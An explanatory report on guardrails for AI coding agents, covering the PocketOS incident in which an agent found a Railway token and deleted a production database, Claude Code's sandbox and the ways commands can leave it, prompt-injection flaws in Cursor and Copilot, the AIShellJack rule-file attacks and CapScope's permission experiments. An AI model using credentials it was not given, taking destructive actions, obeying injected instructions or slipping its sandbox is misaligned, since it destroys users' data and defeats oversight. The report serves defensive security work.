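PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, including one, which the agent quoted afterwards, against running destructive git commands unless the user asked. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting company. A broader rule might have helped, but the model could still have failed to follow it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model told to post its results only to Slack opened a pull request in a public GitHub repository.

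Crane concludes that instructions to a model "are advisory, not enforcing", and that the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits. He notes that Cursor publicly recommends human approval for privileged operations, but he doesn't say whether anyone had to approve this request.

The company's other precaution was a separate staging environment. Fortune (2025) reported that the chief executive of the coding company Replit announced automatic separation between development and production databases after a Replit agent deleted a customer's production data in July 2025. PocketOS already had separate environments, but one token worked in both, so the separation didn't protect the production database once the agent had found the token.

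Newer models can make the same mistake. SecurityLab's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026), a Russian news report from July, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

### What the three guardrails would have done

Removing credentials from environment variables would not have prevented the deletion, because the token was in a file. Removing them from files too would have worked, but only if someone had recognised this token as dangerous. Crane says he would never have stored it had he known what it could do, so a search for dangerous credentials might well have missed it. PocketOS would have had a better chance of preventing the deletion by running the agent in a fresh container with only the repository and whatever the task needed. Even that would have failed if the file was in the repository,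 and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says where it was.

Some critics argued that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." The distinction may matter for deciding who was at fault, but the agent could do the same damage with the token either way.

Even a path allowlist that blocked every write wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because Railway's servers did the deleting and the agent didn't have to change any file on the developer's machine. Write limits matter more for local mistakes, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from August 2026. If the operating system had let that agent write only inside one project, the rest of the home directory should have survived.

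A staged commit would have held back the agent's code, but the deletion didn't go through a commit. Hosting platforms need a similar guardrail, where the agent proposes an infrastructure change and a person applies it. Railway's dashboard works this way, collecting changes for review and applying them only when someone deploys them.

This arrangement seems to have protected another customer's data a month later. In danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, the customer reported that Railway's own agent had erased a production volume. An automated reply pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed the removal as discarded, so Railway had never applied it. The PocketOS agent called the API directly, so its deletion skipped this review.

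### A token that covers only its job

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab disputes this and writes that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

The table applies Railway's list of token types to the PocketOS request. The last row describes a token type that isn't on the list.

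| Token | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|
| Account token | Yes; this is the kind the agent found |
| Workspace token | Yes, if the workspace included the production project |
| Project token for staging | No |
| Project token for production | Probably, because the limit applies to the place and not to the action |
| Token for domain changes only | No |

A staging token would have stopped the deletion, but it might have been useless for Crane's purpose. If he was managing the live service's domains, he needed access to production, and a production token could probably have deleted the volume too. Abdelwahab is right that PocketOS could have used a narrower token, but Crane has good reason to ask for tokens that limit which operations are allowed, as well as the environment. Railway supports detailed permissions through OAuth, a standard way for a user to give an outside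 application limited access, but designed this for applications acting on a user's behalf.

The token was also long-lived. If it had expired an hour after Crane finished with the domains, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Short lifetimes suit occasional jobs like this one. They are harder to use for a script that deploys software every night, because some system has to issue a new token each time, and that system needs a lasting credential of its own. Expiry also gives no protection against a mistake the agent makes during an authorised session, while the token is still valid.

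Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's remote MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. He also says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. But if a developer grants access only to a project without production data, the agent can't delete production data through the server.

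Limiting the MCP connection to one project may not be enough, because the agent may also have Railway's command-line tool. Railway's set-up process for coding agents installs that tool alongside the MCP server, and the set-up page describes the result as "signed in as you". If that login covers the developer's whole account, the agent can use the tool to reach the other projects.

### Limits on reading and on the network

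Read limits keep a token from the agent while leaving it on disk for the developer, who may still need it. The simplest rule confines the agent to the project's directory. This would have protected the PocketOS token if the file was outside that directory. If it was inside, someone would have had to block that particular file.

Blocking the agent's network access would have stopped the deletion regardless of what the agent had read. But an agent working on a staging environment hosted by Railway may need to contact Railway, and a list of approved domains can't separate staging from production if both use the same API address.

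A credential broker could separate them, but it would have to read the body of each request. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which requests normally go to a single address and the body names the operation. A filter that checks only the host and path therefore can't distinguish a request to list volumes from a request to delete one. The broker would need to allow only operations on an approved list and check which environment each request affects, since deleting a staging volume may be part of the job.

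### Confirmation and delay at the hosting company

Crane wants hosting companies to make destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, probably wouldn't meet that standard, because an agent that can find a volume's identifier can usually find its name. A message to a person's phone would work as long as the agent can't read it, but automated jobs would then have to wait for someone to answer. Developers often delete test databases, so a company might require confirmation only in production.

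Railway chose to delay deletion instead. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so customers could undo the deletion, but the API removed them immediately. In another forum thread, sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway representative explains that the PocketOS request used an operation without the grace period, and that Railway has since added one.

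A 48-hour delay before deletion lets automated jobs continue, and someone only has to notice a mistake within that time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have let him undo the deletion. The delay protects a database less well if nobody uses it over a weekend, though Railway emails the customer a restoration link.

The delay also doesn't cover every way of destroying data. muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after accidentally replacing a production volume on 7 May, less than two weeks after Crane's post. According to the reply, the 48-hour period applies when a customer deletes a volume, but not when they wipe it, which erases the contents and keeps the volume. An agent that wiped a volume could therefore still cause a permanent loss.

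### Backups that the same token can't delete

Crane called the volume's backups "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". By February 2026, Railway's documentation included in a list of limitations that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer, tlonny, had also raised the problem before the incident, in the thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The customer often wiped test volumes and worried about one day wiping production by mistake.

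How much data a company loses depends on the newest copy that survives. Let $K$ be all the copies of a database, including the live one, $a_k$ the age of copy $k$, and $D$ the copies that the agent's credentials can delete. If the agent deletes everything it can reach, the company loses the most recent

$$L = \min_{k \in K \setminus D} a_k$$

of its data. The PocketOS token could delete the live database and the volume's backups. The newest copy outside $D$ seemed to be three months old, so $L$ was three months. A fresh backup every hour wouldn't have reduced it if Railway had kept those backups with the volume.

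PocketOS had a more recent copy of its data than it knew. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data in case a data centre fails. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored, but an offsite backup would explain how PocketOS got its recent data back. Railway has since started delaying the deletion of backups as well.

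Customers shouldn't count on the same rescue. In its August 2026 documentation, Railway still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends logical dumps, which export the database's contents to a separate file, as protection against losing the volume. A daily dump stored with another company would have kept $L$ to about 24 hours. The credential for that storage also has to be out of the agent's reach. The dump job can use a credential that can add files but not delete or overwrite them, so the older copies remain intact even if the credential is stolen.

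The formula leaves out recovery time. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could restore anything. He wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they will recover lost data. A company with its own database dump can start restoring without waiting for the host, and if it has practised restoring, it will know roughly how many hours its customers will be without their bookings.

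## Claude Code: write limits enforced by the operating system

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often runs on a developer's own computer, where a stray command can damage files outside the project. Its sandbox has the operating system block the agent's shell commands from writing outside the project directory. These writes fail during the run, before any file changes, whereas GitHub's path rules check a patch after the agent has finished.

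The sandbox is off by default. A developer can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows), but commands on Windows itself run without it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the sandbox in October 2025, partly because developers who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they are approving. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox blocked.

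### A rule on the edit tool and a limit on the process

A rule that limits the agent's edit tool to files in `docs/` doesn't apply to shell commands, which can still change `package.json`. The harness could also inspect the text of each command, but a command that runs the tests doesn't name the files those tests will write.

Checks on command text can also have gaps. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cursor before version 2.3, commands built into the shell bypassed the list of permitted commands, even when that list was empty.

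The operating system is in a better position to enforce the limit, because every program has to ask it for permission to open a file for writing:

1. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox, which has a list of writable directories.
2. The command starts other programs, such as a test runner, and each of them inherits the sandbox's limits.
3. One of the tests tries to write to a file outside the listed directories.
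4. The operating system refuses, and the test receives an error.

On Linux, Claude Code uses a program called bubblewrap, which gives the command its own view of the file system, most of it read-only. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. In both cases, the limit applies regardless of the command's purpose or wording.

Claude Code also merges paths from its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. When the sandbox is on, a single rule against editing a file can therefore stop both the edit tool and shell commands from changing it.

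### What each limit covers

The built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. Developers can restrict all of Claude Code by running it in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that applies the same operating-system limits to a whole program.

| Component | With the built-in sandbox | With all of Claude Code inside a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Limited by the operating system | Limited by the boundary |
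| Built-in tools that read and edit files | Permission rules only | Permission rules and the boundary |
| Hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points | The developer's full access | Limited by the boundary |
| Local MCP servers | The developer's full access | Limited by the boundary |

In its comparison of isolation methods, Anthropic says the built-in sandbox is not enough for fully unattended runs. An agent that starts whenever a stranger opens an issue should therefore also have the outer boundary.

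The default writable area is also larger than many tasks require. Commands can write to the directory where Claude Code is working, a temporary directory and any directories the developer adds. If the documentation agent worked from the top of the repository, its commands could change nearly all of the source code. Starting it inside `docs/` would narrow the writable part of the repository to the documentation pages, though the file tools would still need a matching rule. Because git keeps its records at the top of the repository, the agent probably couldn't commit its work from `docs/`, which suits a staged commit.

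### Reading is much less restricted than writing

By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials. An agent like the one at PocketOS could still find a forgotten token in another directory. The network limit would be a better obstacle, because no domains are permitted by default and a new host needs approval.

Sandboxed commands can read a developer's SSH keys by default, so keeping the keys safe depends on where those commands can send data. At launch, Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal the keys. In its current documentation, Anthropic says that the sandbox isn't a complete isolation boundary and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a route for stolen data.

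The two kinds of limit also depend on each other. A command with unrestricted network access can send out whatever it reads. If network access is restricted but writes are not, the command can alter a program that has network access, and the change takes effect when someone runs that program.

Developers can use one setting to stop commands from reading the home directory and other places that hold user files, apart from the project and certain exceptions. Another setting blocks access to named credential files and removes named environment variables. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of these, so the developer has to identify each one. If a command needs a credential, the sandbox's proxy can act as a credential broker.

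The sandbox's `denyRead` list stops shell commands from reading the paths on it, but the built-in Read tool can still open those paths if the permission rules allow. A developer who wants to keep a file from the agent has to restrict both shell commands and the Read tool.

### How a command can leave the sandbox

First, the sandbox may never start. If a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit instead, which is better for an automated job because there may be nobody watching for a warning.

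An agent can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, a person approves the retry, another model judges it, Claude Code denies it, or the command runs without review. A rule that already permits the command also permits the retry. Developers can turn retries off by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, but before version 2.1.285, a project's own settings could turn them back on.

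Finally, developers can exclude commands that don't work in the sandbox, such as Docker commands. If `docker compose` is excluded, it runs with the developer's full access and follows instructions in a project file. The agent can edit that file from within the sandbox and then have Docker carry out the instructions outside the sandbox. A developer who needs Docker could run the whole session in a virtual machine instead.

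### Resolving a path before comparing it

A path allowlist has to check the file's real location, because several paths can lead to the same file. A relative path starts from the current directory, and `..` means the directory above. A symbolic link is an entry that points to another file or directory.

Suppose the project is in `/home/ana/site`, and the agent may write only in its `docs` directory. Inside `docs` is a link called `shared`, which points to `/home/ana/notes`. A naive check accepts any path that begins with the letters `docs`:

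| Path the agent requests | Real location | Naive check | Correct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs/install.md` | `/home/ana/site/docs/install.md` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `docs/../package.json` | `/home/ana/site/package.json` | Accepts | Refuses |
| `docs/shared/todo.md` | `/home/ana/notes/todo.md` | Accepts | Refuses |
| `docs-old/install.md` | `/home/ana/site/docs-old/install.md` | Accepts | Refuses |

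The correct check starts from the current directory, follows each link and `..` in order, and then compares whole directory names. If the file doesn't exist yet, the check resolves the directory that will contain it. Let $\rho(p)$ be the real location of path $p$, $A$ the permitted directories and $P$ the protected paths, with everything below them included in both. The check permits a write only if

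$$\rho(p) \in A \setminus P.$$

If a harness resolves the path and writes the file in two separate steps, another program could still replace a directory with a link after the first step and before the second. Having the operating system check the path as it opens the file avoids this gap.

On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so Anthropic tells developers who use the sandbox runtime to include `/private/tmp` in their list of allowed paths.

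Letter case can cause a similar mistake. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes a Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-59944, in which the check on protected files was case-sensitive but some file systems weren't. A differently capitalised name could therefore get past the check and reach the protected file. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7. The same mistake does less harm in an allowlist, where an unrecognised spelling normally leads to a refusal.

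### Files inside the project that stay blocked

A write limit contains the agent only if programs with greater access don't later run what it wrote. Anthropic therefore blocks commands from writing to some files even though the surrounding directory is writable:

- Git hooks are programs that git runs automatically, for example before a commit. A developer's next commit would run an altered hook with the developer's full access.
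- Git's configuration can name other programs for git to start.
- Editor settings, such as those in `.vscode` and `.idea`, can define commands or change what the editor permits.
- Claude Code's settings can grant permissions and add hooks, and `.mcp.json` can add a tool server. Claude Code runs both hooks and local servers outside the sandbox.
- Shell startup files run when a developer opens a new terminal session.

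GitHub's protected-file list covers some of these when the agent proposes a patch. But git never includes its own `.git` directory in a commit, so a check on the patch can't detect an altered hook there. On a developer's machine, the block has to apply when the agent tries to write.

Developers can't exempt individual files from Anthropic's list. They can turn off the sandbox's file limits altogether, but a project's settings file can't do this, so a downloaded repository can't remove the protection. The block sometimes interferes with legitimate work. For example, switching branches fails if git has to replace a protected file. The developer can then run that command in another terminal.

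Protection is harder when a project contains other projects. On macOS, the sandbox runtime checks each write against its built-in blocks, so they cover repositories created during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the paths to block only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect anything the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review those new files after an unattended run.

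### CurXecute and the Copilot settings flaw

Two flaws from 2025 let an agent turn a file write into command execution. In both, the agent changed a settings file inside the project, where developers normally expect the agent to work.

CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135) was a vulnerability in Cursor. SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* describes a demonstration by Aim Labs in which untrusted text from a connected service such as Slack contained an injected instruction. The instruction led the agent to write a configuration file for tool servers, and Cursor then ran the command in that file. According to SecurityWeek, this happened before the user had accepted the suggested edit.

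Cursor required approval to edit an existing file of this kind but not to create one, so the attack worked in projects that didn't have the file yet, as NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) explains. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) describes the same gap for editor settings. Cursor fixed both in version 1.3.9. The researchers had reported CurXecute privately on 7 July 2025, and Tenable says nobody exploited it before the disclosure.

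Any list of protected files therefore has to include files that don't exist yet. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox protects these files by putting an empty, read-only placeholder at each path while a command runs.

The flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, involved a project setting that turned off all requests for confirmation. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how a hijacked agent could change the setting without approval and then run commands on the developer's machine.

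The editor asked the user to keep or undo each change. But GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent had already saved the file by then, so a program watching it could act on the new contents immediately. Undoing the edit couldn't reverse a command that had already run.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in its August 2025 updates. The vulnerability database GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 as affected. Around the same time, GitHub reported that VS Code had stopped the agent from editing files outside the project. The preview version also required confirmation before edits to sensitive files.

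Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this confirmation doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and that automatic approval can bypass it. An operating-system sandbox around shell commands alone wouldn't have prevented the change in either 2025 case, because the editor's own file tools could make it. Developers need to protect these files from both shell commands and the editor's file tools.

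### AIShellJack: malicious rule files in two editors

The Cursor and Copilot flaws were individual bugs, and the vendors fixed them. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines a more general problem, in which an agent that can already run commands reads a file containing instructions to run harmful ones. Its test system, AIShellJack, has 314 malicious instructions based on 70 techniques from a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

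The researchers put each instruction in a coding rule file. Developers often download these files to tell an agent how to write code for a particular language. The researchers then opened a real project in the editor, asked the agent to refactor it (reorganise the code without changing its behaviour) and recorded the commands it ran. The agents could run commands without approval.

With Cursor choosing the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded across five projects. The researchers also compared editors and models on one TypeScript project:

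| Editor and model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8%; the paper gives both figures |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent ran the intended command, even if the command didn't finish. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The automated scoring was right in 99.1% of them, and 89.6% of the successful attacks did everything the attacker wanted. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences between the configurations may be due to chance.

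The tested products are now badly out of date. The researchers used Cursor 1.2.2 and VS Code 1.102 and date the study to May 2025. The paper's April 2026 revision and the researchers' article the following month kept those versions. Cursor 1.2.2 predates the fix for CurXecute, and vendors have since replaced both named models. In GitInject's more recent tests, the newest Claude and GPT models resisted every attack placed in an instruction file. The 84% figure is therefore good evidence that rule files could control agents in 2025, but a poor estimate of how often the same attacks would work today.

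Liu and colleagues didn't test a sandbox, but their attack categories suggest which attacks one would block. Some attacks created user accounts, altered login settings or scheduled commands to run later. These normally require writes outside the project, so Claude Code's sandbox should block them. Attacks that explored the computer succeeded 91.1% of the time when Cursor chose the model automatically. Many of these only read information, which the sandbox's default settings largely permit.

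### Tests, build scripts and dependencies

Liu and colleagues also tested whether blocking the terminal would be enough. They changed the attack to make the agent write the harmful command into a source file, and it did so in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). This figure doesn't measure how many developers would have run the code. But developers routinely run their project's code, and running it in a separate terminal gives it full access to the computer.

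A list of protected files can't solve this problem for an agent that writes software. The agent may need to edit tests, build scripts and the list of packages the project installs. All of these lead to code that someone will run, and blocking edits to them would prevent much of the agent's work. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that a VS Code developer made a similar point, warning against treating task files as the only risk in a trusted project.

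If Claude Code runs an altered test inside its sandbox, the test can't write outside the permitted directories or contact an unapproved host. Neither limit applies when the developer runs the same test in an ordinary terminal.

Installed packages are easy to overlook. JavaScript projects usually store them inside the project directory and exclude them from git, so an agent could alter one without the change appearing in the diff. A reviewer might approve a harmless patch and then run the altered package while testing the patch. Deleting and reinstalling the packages would remove the change, provided the reviewer has first checked the project's list of packages.

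Even a clean repository may lead to harmful code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration in which a documented setup step downloaded the harmful command only when the step ran, so reviewers and scanners had little to find beforehand. The agent was trying to complete the developer's request and fix an error, and the attacker gained access under the developer's account.

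It is safer to test an agent's work by copying only the reviewed patch into a fresh container, reinstalling the packages and running the tests there without credentials and with only the network access they require. This takes longer than running the tests in the working directory, but a harmful test then has no personal files to read and no production services to change.

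## CapScope: path allowlists measured in 300 runs

A write limit that covers a whole project still lets an agent change every file in it. Bouras and colleagues designed CapScope, a harness that checks paths at write time, to restrict writes to the files a task needs, and then to restrict them further for each agent working on the task. In their experiment, giving each agent its own permissions prevented more than twice as many attacks as using one shared list fitted to the task.

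### How CapScope sets permissions

CapScope adds a permission check to Pi, an open-source coding agent. It is meant for tasks that an orchestrator, an agent that plans and delegates, divides among sub-agents. A task goes as follows:

1. A developer asks for a change. A language model receives only the request and the names of the project's files and directories, and predicts which files and commands the task will need.
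2. Ordinary software checks the prediction, turns it into a ceiling (the most that any agent may do during the task) and freezes it. No agent has read the contents of a file yet.
3. The orchestrator reads the project and delegates subtasks. For each sub-agent, it requests the permissions that the subtask seems to need. The software adds any that the sub-agent's role normally requires, discards whatever exceeds the ceiling and stores the rest where no model can alter them.
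4. Before every tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent making the call. If they don't cover it, the harness blocks the call and tells the agent.

The ceiling is set before anyone opens a file, so an instruction hidden in a file's contents can't raise it, though one hidden in the file's name might. Bouras and colleagues didn't test that case.

For writes, let $\Pi_i$ be the list of files and directories that agent $i$ may change, and $\rho(p)$ the real location of path $p$ once the harness has resolved any links. Write $x \sqsubseteq \pi$ if $x$ is $\pi$ itself or lies somewhere below it. Agent $i$ may write to $p$ only if

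$$\exists\, \pi \in \Pi_i : \rho(p) \sqsubseteq \pi.$$

In words, the file's real location has to be on that agent's own list or inside a directory on the list. Each agent's list also has to fit inside the task's ceiling $\Pi_{\text{task}}$:

$$\forall\, \pi \in \Pi_i \;\; \exists\, \pi' \in \Pi_{\text{task}} : \pi \sqsubseteq \pi'.$$

If the ceiling is `src/`, a sub-agent can receive the single file `src/parser.py`. If the ceiling is `src/parser.py`, no sub-agent can receive `src/`.

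Commands have their own allowlist, which names the permitted programs and the arguments that must come first. The harness splits a compound command and checks each part, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover another command chained to the test command.

CapScope assumes that the request comes from someone the operator trusts. The documentation agent works from a stranger's issue, so a ceiling predicted from the issue could include whatever the stranger asked for. The maintainers would have to set the ceiling themselves, for example to `docs/`, and use CapScope only to divide it among the agents.

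### Five repairs and five hiding places

The test tasks were five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing set of tests. One bug was an off-by-one error in a date range, and another applied a discount in the wrong case. Four agents worked on each repair. An orchestrator diagnosed the problem, a runner ran the tests, a patcher edited the source code, and a verifier ran the tests again. The researchers kept these four roles in every run so that they were comparing permissions rather than teams of agents.

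The researchers tried the injected instruction in each of the five places they had identified, from the README to the test output. The instruction was either to run a utility that came with the project or to write to a project file. Neither action would look alarming during ordinary maintenance, but no repair required either one. Each action left a marker on disk that a normal repair never creates, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if they found the marker afterwards.

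They compared four permission schemes:

- With no policy, every agent could use every tool freely.
- A fixed denylist blocked familiar dangers, such as access to files that usually hold credentials, and obviously destructive commands.
- A task allowlist permitted only what the repair seemed to need. A model generated it from the request and the project's structure before any agent read the injected text, and all four agents shared it.
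- CapScope gave each agent separate permissions under a task-wide ceiling.

The researchers ran every combination three times, which gives $4 \times 5 \times 5 \times 3 = 300$ runs. They used one model, qwen3.5-flash, in May 2026.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
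| Task allowlist, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate permissions per agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

CapScope's denylist was almost useless here because the injected actions were ordinary project operations that nobody had thought to forbid, so the attacks didn't need to bypass it. Real denylists often fail even against the commands they are meant to stop. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be evaded, depending on the type of bypass.

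The table combines results for file and command permissions. Bouras and colleagues don't report separate results for running a utility and writing a file, so the numbers don't show how much a path allowlist would achieve alone.

The harness's log helps separate the effect of the permissions from the model's own caution. The model tried the injected action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs. The harness blocked every attempt in 31 of those runs and allowed one attempt in each of the other 3. The model never tried the action in the remaining 41 runs, so those runs did not test the permissions. The guardrail's failure rate is therefore closer to 3 in 34, about 9%, than to 3 in 75.

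### Why the shared allowlist failed so often

A shared list has to cover everything that any agent on the task legitimately does. If $\Pi_{\text{runner}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{patcher}}$ are the files that two of the agents need to change, the shared list must satisfy

$$\Pi_{\text{shared}} \supseteq \Pi_{\text{runner}} \cup \Pi_{\text{patcher}}.$$

The runner needs to change nothing, but it receives the patcher's permissions anyway.

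Bouras and colleagues illustrate this with the hypothetical signing-key case that opens their paper, which wasn't one of the five test tasks. A developer asks the agent to fix a login module whose tests are failing. An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking notice claiming that the project's signing key has changed and giving a replacement. If the agent puts the attacker's key into the source code and someone commits it, the attacker can forge the tokens that identify logged-in users.

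The key is in `src/auth/keys.py`, an ordinary source file, so a denylist of password files and destructive commands would not block the edit. The task allowlist also permits it, because the repair requires changes somewhere under `src/`. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the notice is the runner, which has no write permission, so the harness blocks the edit.

The protection depends on which agent reads the instruction. A runner whose write is refused may report the supposed key change to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator accepts the report, it can pass the edit to the patcher, which is allowed to write under `src/`. The patcher might also read the same instruction in a source comment. Separate permissions work best when each agent's allowlist is short, because a patcher that may edit only the file with the bug couldn't replace the key, whatever it had read.

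### Three attacks through the instruction file

All three successful attacks on CapScope came through the instruction file, `AGENTS.md`:

| Location of the injected text | Successes with the shared allowlist | Successes with CapScope |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| README | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Skill file | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Source comment | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Test output | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

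Bouras and colleagues give two explanations. Sometimes a sub-agent received more access than its subtask required, such as a whole directory when it needed one file. In other cases, the injected text influenced how the orchestrator described the subtask. The orchestrator, or the software that fills in missing permissions, then gave the sub-agent the permission the attacker wanted. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the deputy handing over permissions. In both cases the ceiling already covered the harmful action, so the check before each call allowed it.

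A tighter ceiling would have prevented these attacks if the repair did not need the extra permission. An operator could also set permissions by role before the orchestrator reads anything, rather than let it choose them during the task. The patcher would then need an allowlist that covers every repair it might have to make.

Each zero in the table means no successes in 15 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20% by the Wilson interval used in the GitInject study. The 15 runs were five tasks repeated three times each, so they are weaker evidence than runs of 15 different tasks would be.

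### How much depends on the model and the attack

With a different model, there could be far fewer attacks to prevent. *Progent* (2025) describes an earlier system that also has a language model write permissions for each task. On AgentDojo's office-style jobs, such as handling email and bank transfers, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39.9% of the time with GPT-4o but only 6.8% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4. Progent reduced these rates to 1.0% and 0.5%. A team that uses a resistant model should expect a smaller reduction than CapScope's drop from 47 successful attacks to 3, but the allowlist would still limit the agent when the model is fooled.

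Progent also did well with a single policy for several agents. In a test with a coordinator and six specialised agents, one shared policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had worked without it, whereas CapScope's shared allowlist let through 33 of 47. The difference is probably due to the choice of attacks. Summarising an email doesn't require a bank transfer, so an injected transfer is easy to distinguish from the task. Bouras and colleagues chose actions close to normal repair work, which a permission list for repairs is more likely to include. The multi-agent test didn't use Progent's option to give each sub-agent its own policy, so CapScope's main idea has little independent support so far.

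The repairs were also small. Predicting the right files from a request and a list of names is fairly easy when a project has one bug. It would be much harder for a large reorganisation of the code or a library upgrade, where the agent discovers what it has to change as it goes. Jha and colleagues recommend deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't also change the build pipeline. But they say the effectiveness of such runtime checks is untested in software repositories, and five short repairs provide only a little evidence about it.

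### What a permitted command can still do

CapScope doesn't control what a permitted program does once it starts, so the runner can execute harmful project code by running the tests. A hijacked patcher could also write harmful code into the file it is repairing, and the verifier would then run it.

The command check also doesn't cover redirection, a shell feature that sends a program's output into a file. An agent without write permission might therefore still create or overwrite a file through a command it is allowed to use. Bouras and colleagues rely on a sandbox to prevent this. One sandbox around the whole task wouldn't be enough to protect the signing key, because it would have to leave `src/` writable for the patcher. The runner would need its own stricter sandbox, with the source code read-only. This should be easier to set up because CapScope already runs sub-agents as separate processes.

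CapScope does little to keep data secret. In the experiment, every agent could read the repository by default and could search or list files outside its assigned paths. The experiment measured whether an injected action happened, not whether any information left the machine. Token stripping, as in Codex cloud, would still be necessary because an agent could copy a forgotten token into a file it was allowed to edit.

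### Slower runs and blocked repairs

CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, four fewer than with no policy and the same number as the shared allowlist. The logs show what happened in the seven failures:

- In two, the predicted ceiling left out permission to edit the source file with the bug, so the patcher couldn't make the repair.
- In two, the runner worked out the correct edit but had no permission to make it, and the orchestrator never passed the edit to the patcher.
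- In three, the tests passed in the end, but the run had reached its 15-minute limit and counted as a failure.

Only the first two failures came from permission limits that were too strict. The next two came from dividing the work, since an agent with broader permissions would have made the edit itself.

The effect on run time was larger. A run took 316 seconds on average, more than twice as long as with no policy. The median was lower, at 208 seconds, because five runs that hit the time limit pulled up the mean. Checking a path takes almost no time, so most of the delay probably came from extra calls to the model. Agents often tried again after a refusal, with repeated attempts in 27 of the 34 runs in which the model tried the injected action. CapScope can ask a person to approve a missing permission, but the researchers turned this off. A person could have ended some of those loops at the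 first refusal and approved the two repairs that the ceiling blocked.

Narrow permissions can reduce success by far more than the four repairs lost in CapScope. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests PORTICO, a system that enforces a written contract for each task, listing what the agent may use at the start and what it may request later. On 37 coding tasks, many of which needed files beyond the starting set, the agent succeeded in 21% of runs with only that set, 87% when it could also request the contract's additional permissions, and 97% with broad access. CapScope's loss was therefore probably small partly because the files its repairs needed were easy to predict.

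PORTICO also withdraws an additional permission once the agent has finished the step that needed it. In ten runs, it refused every later attempt to reread a file, while an otherwise identical version that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten. This matters most in long tasks, where an agent might read an injected instruction hours after it needed a particular file.

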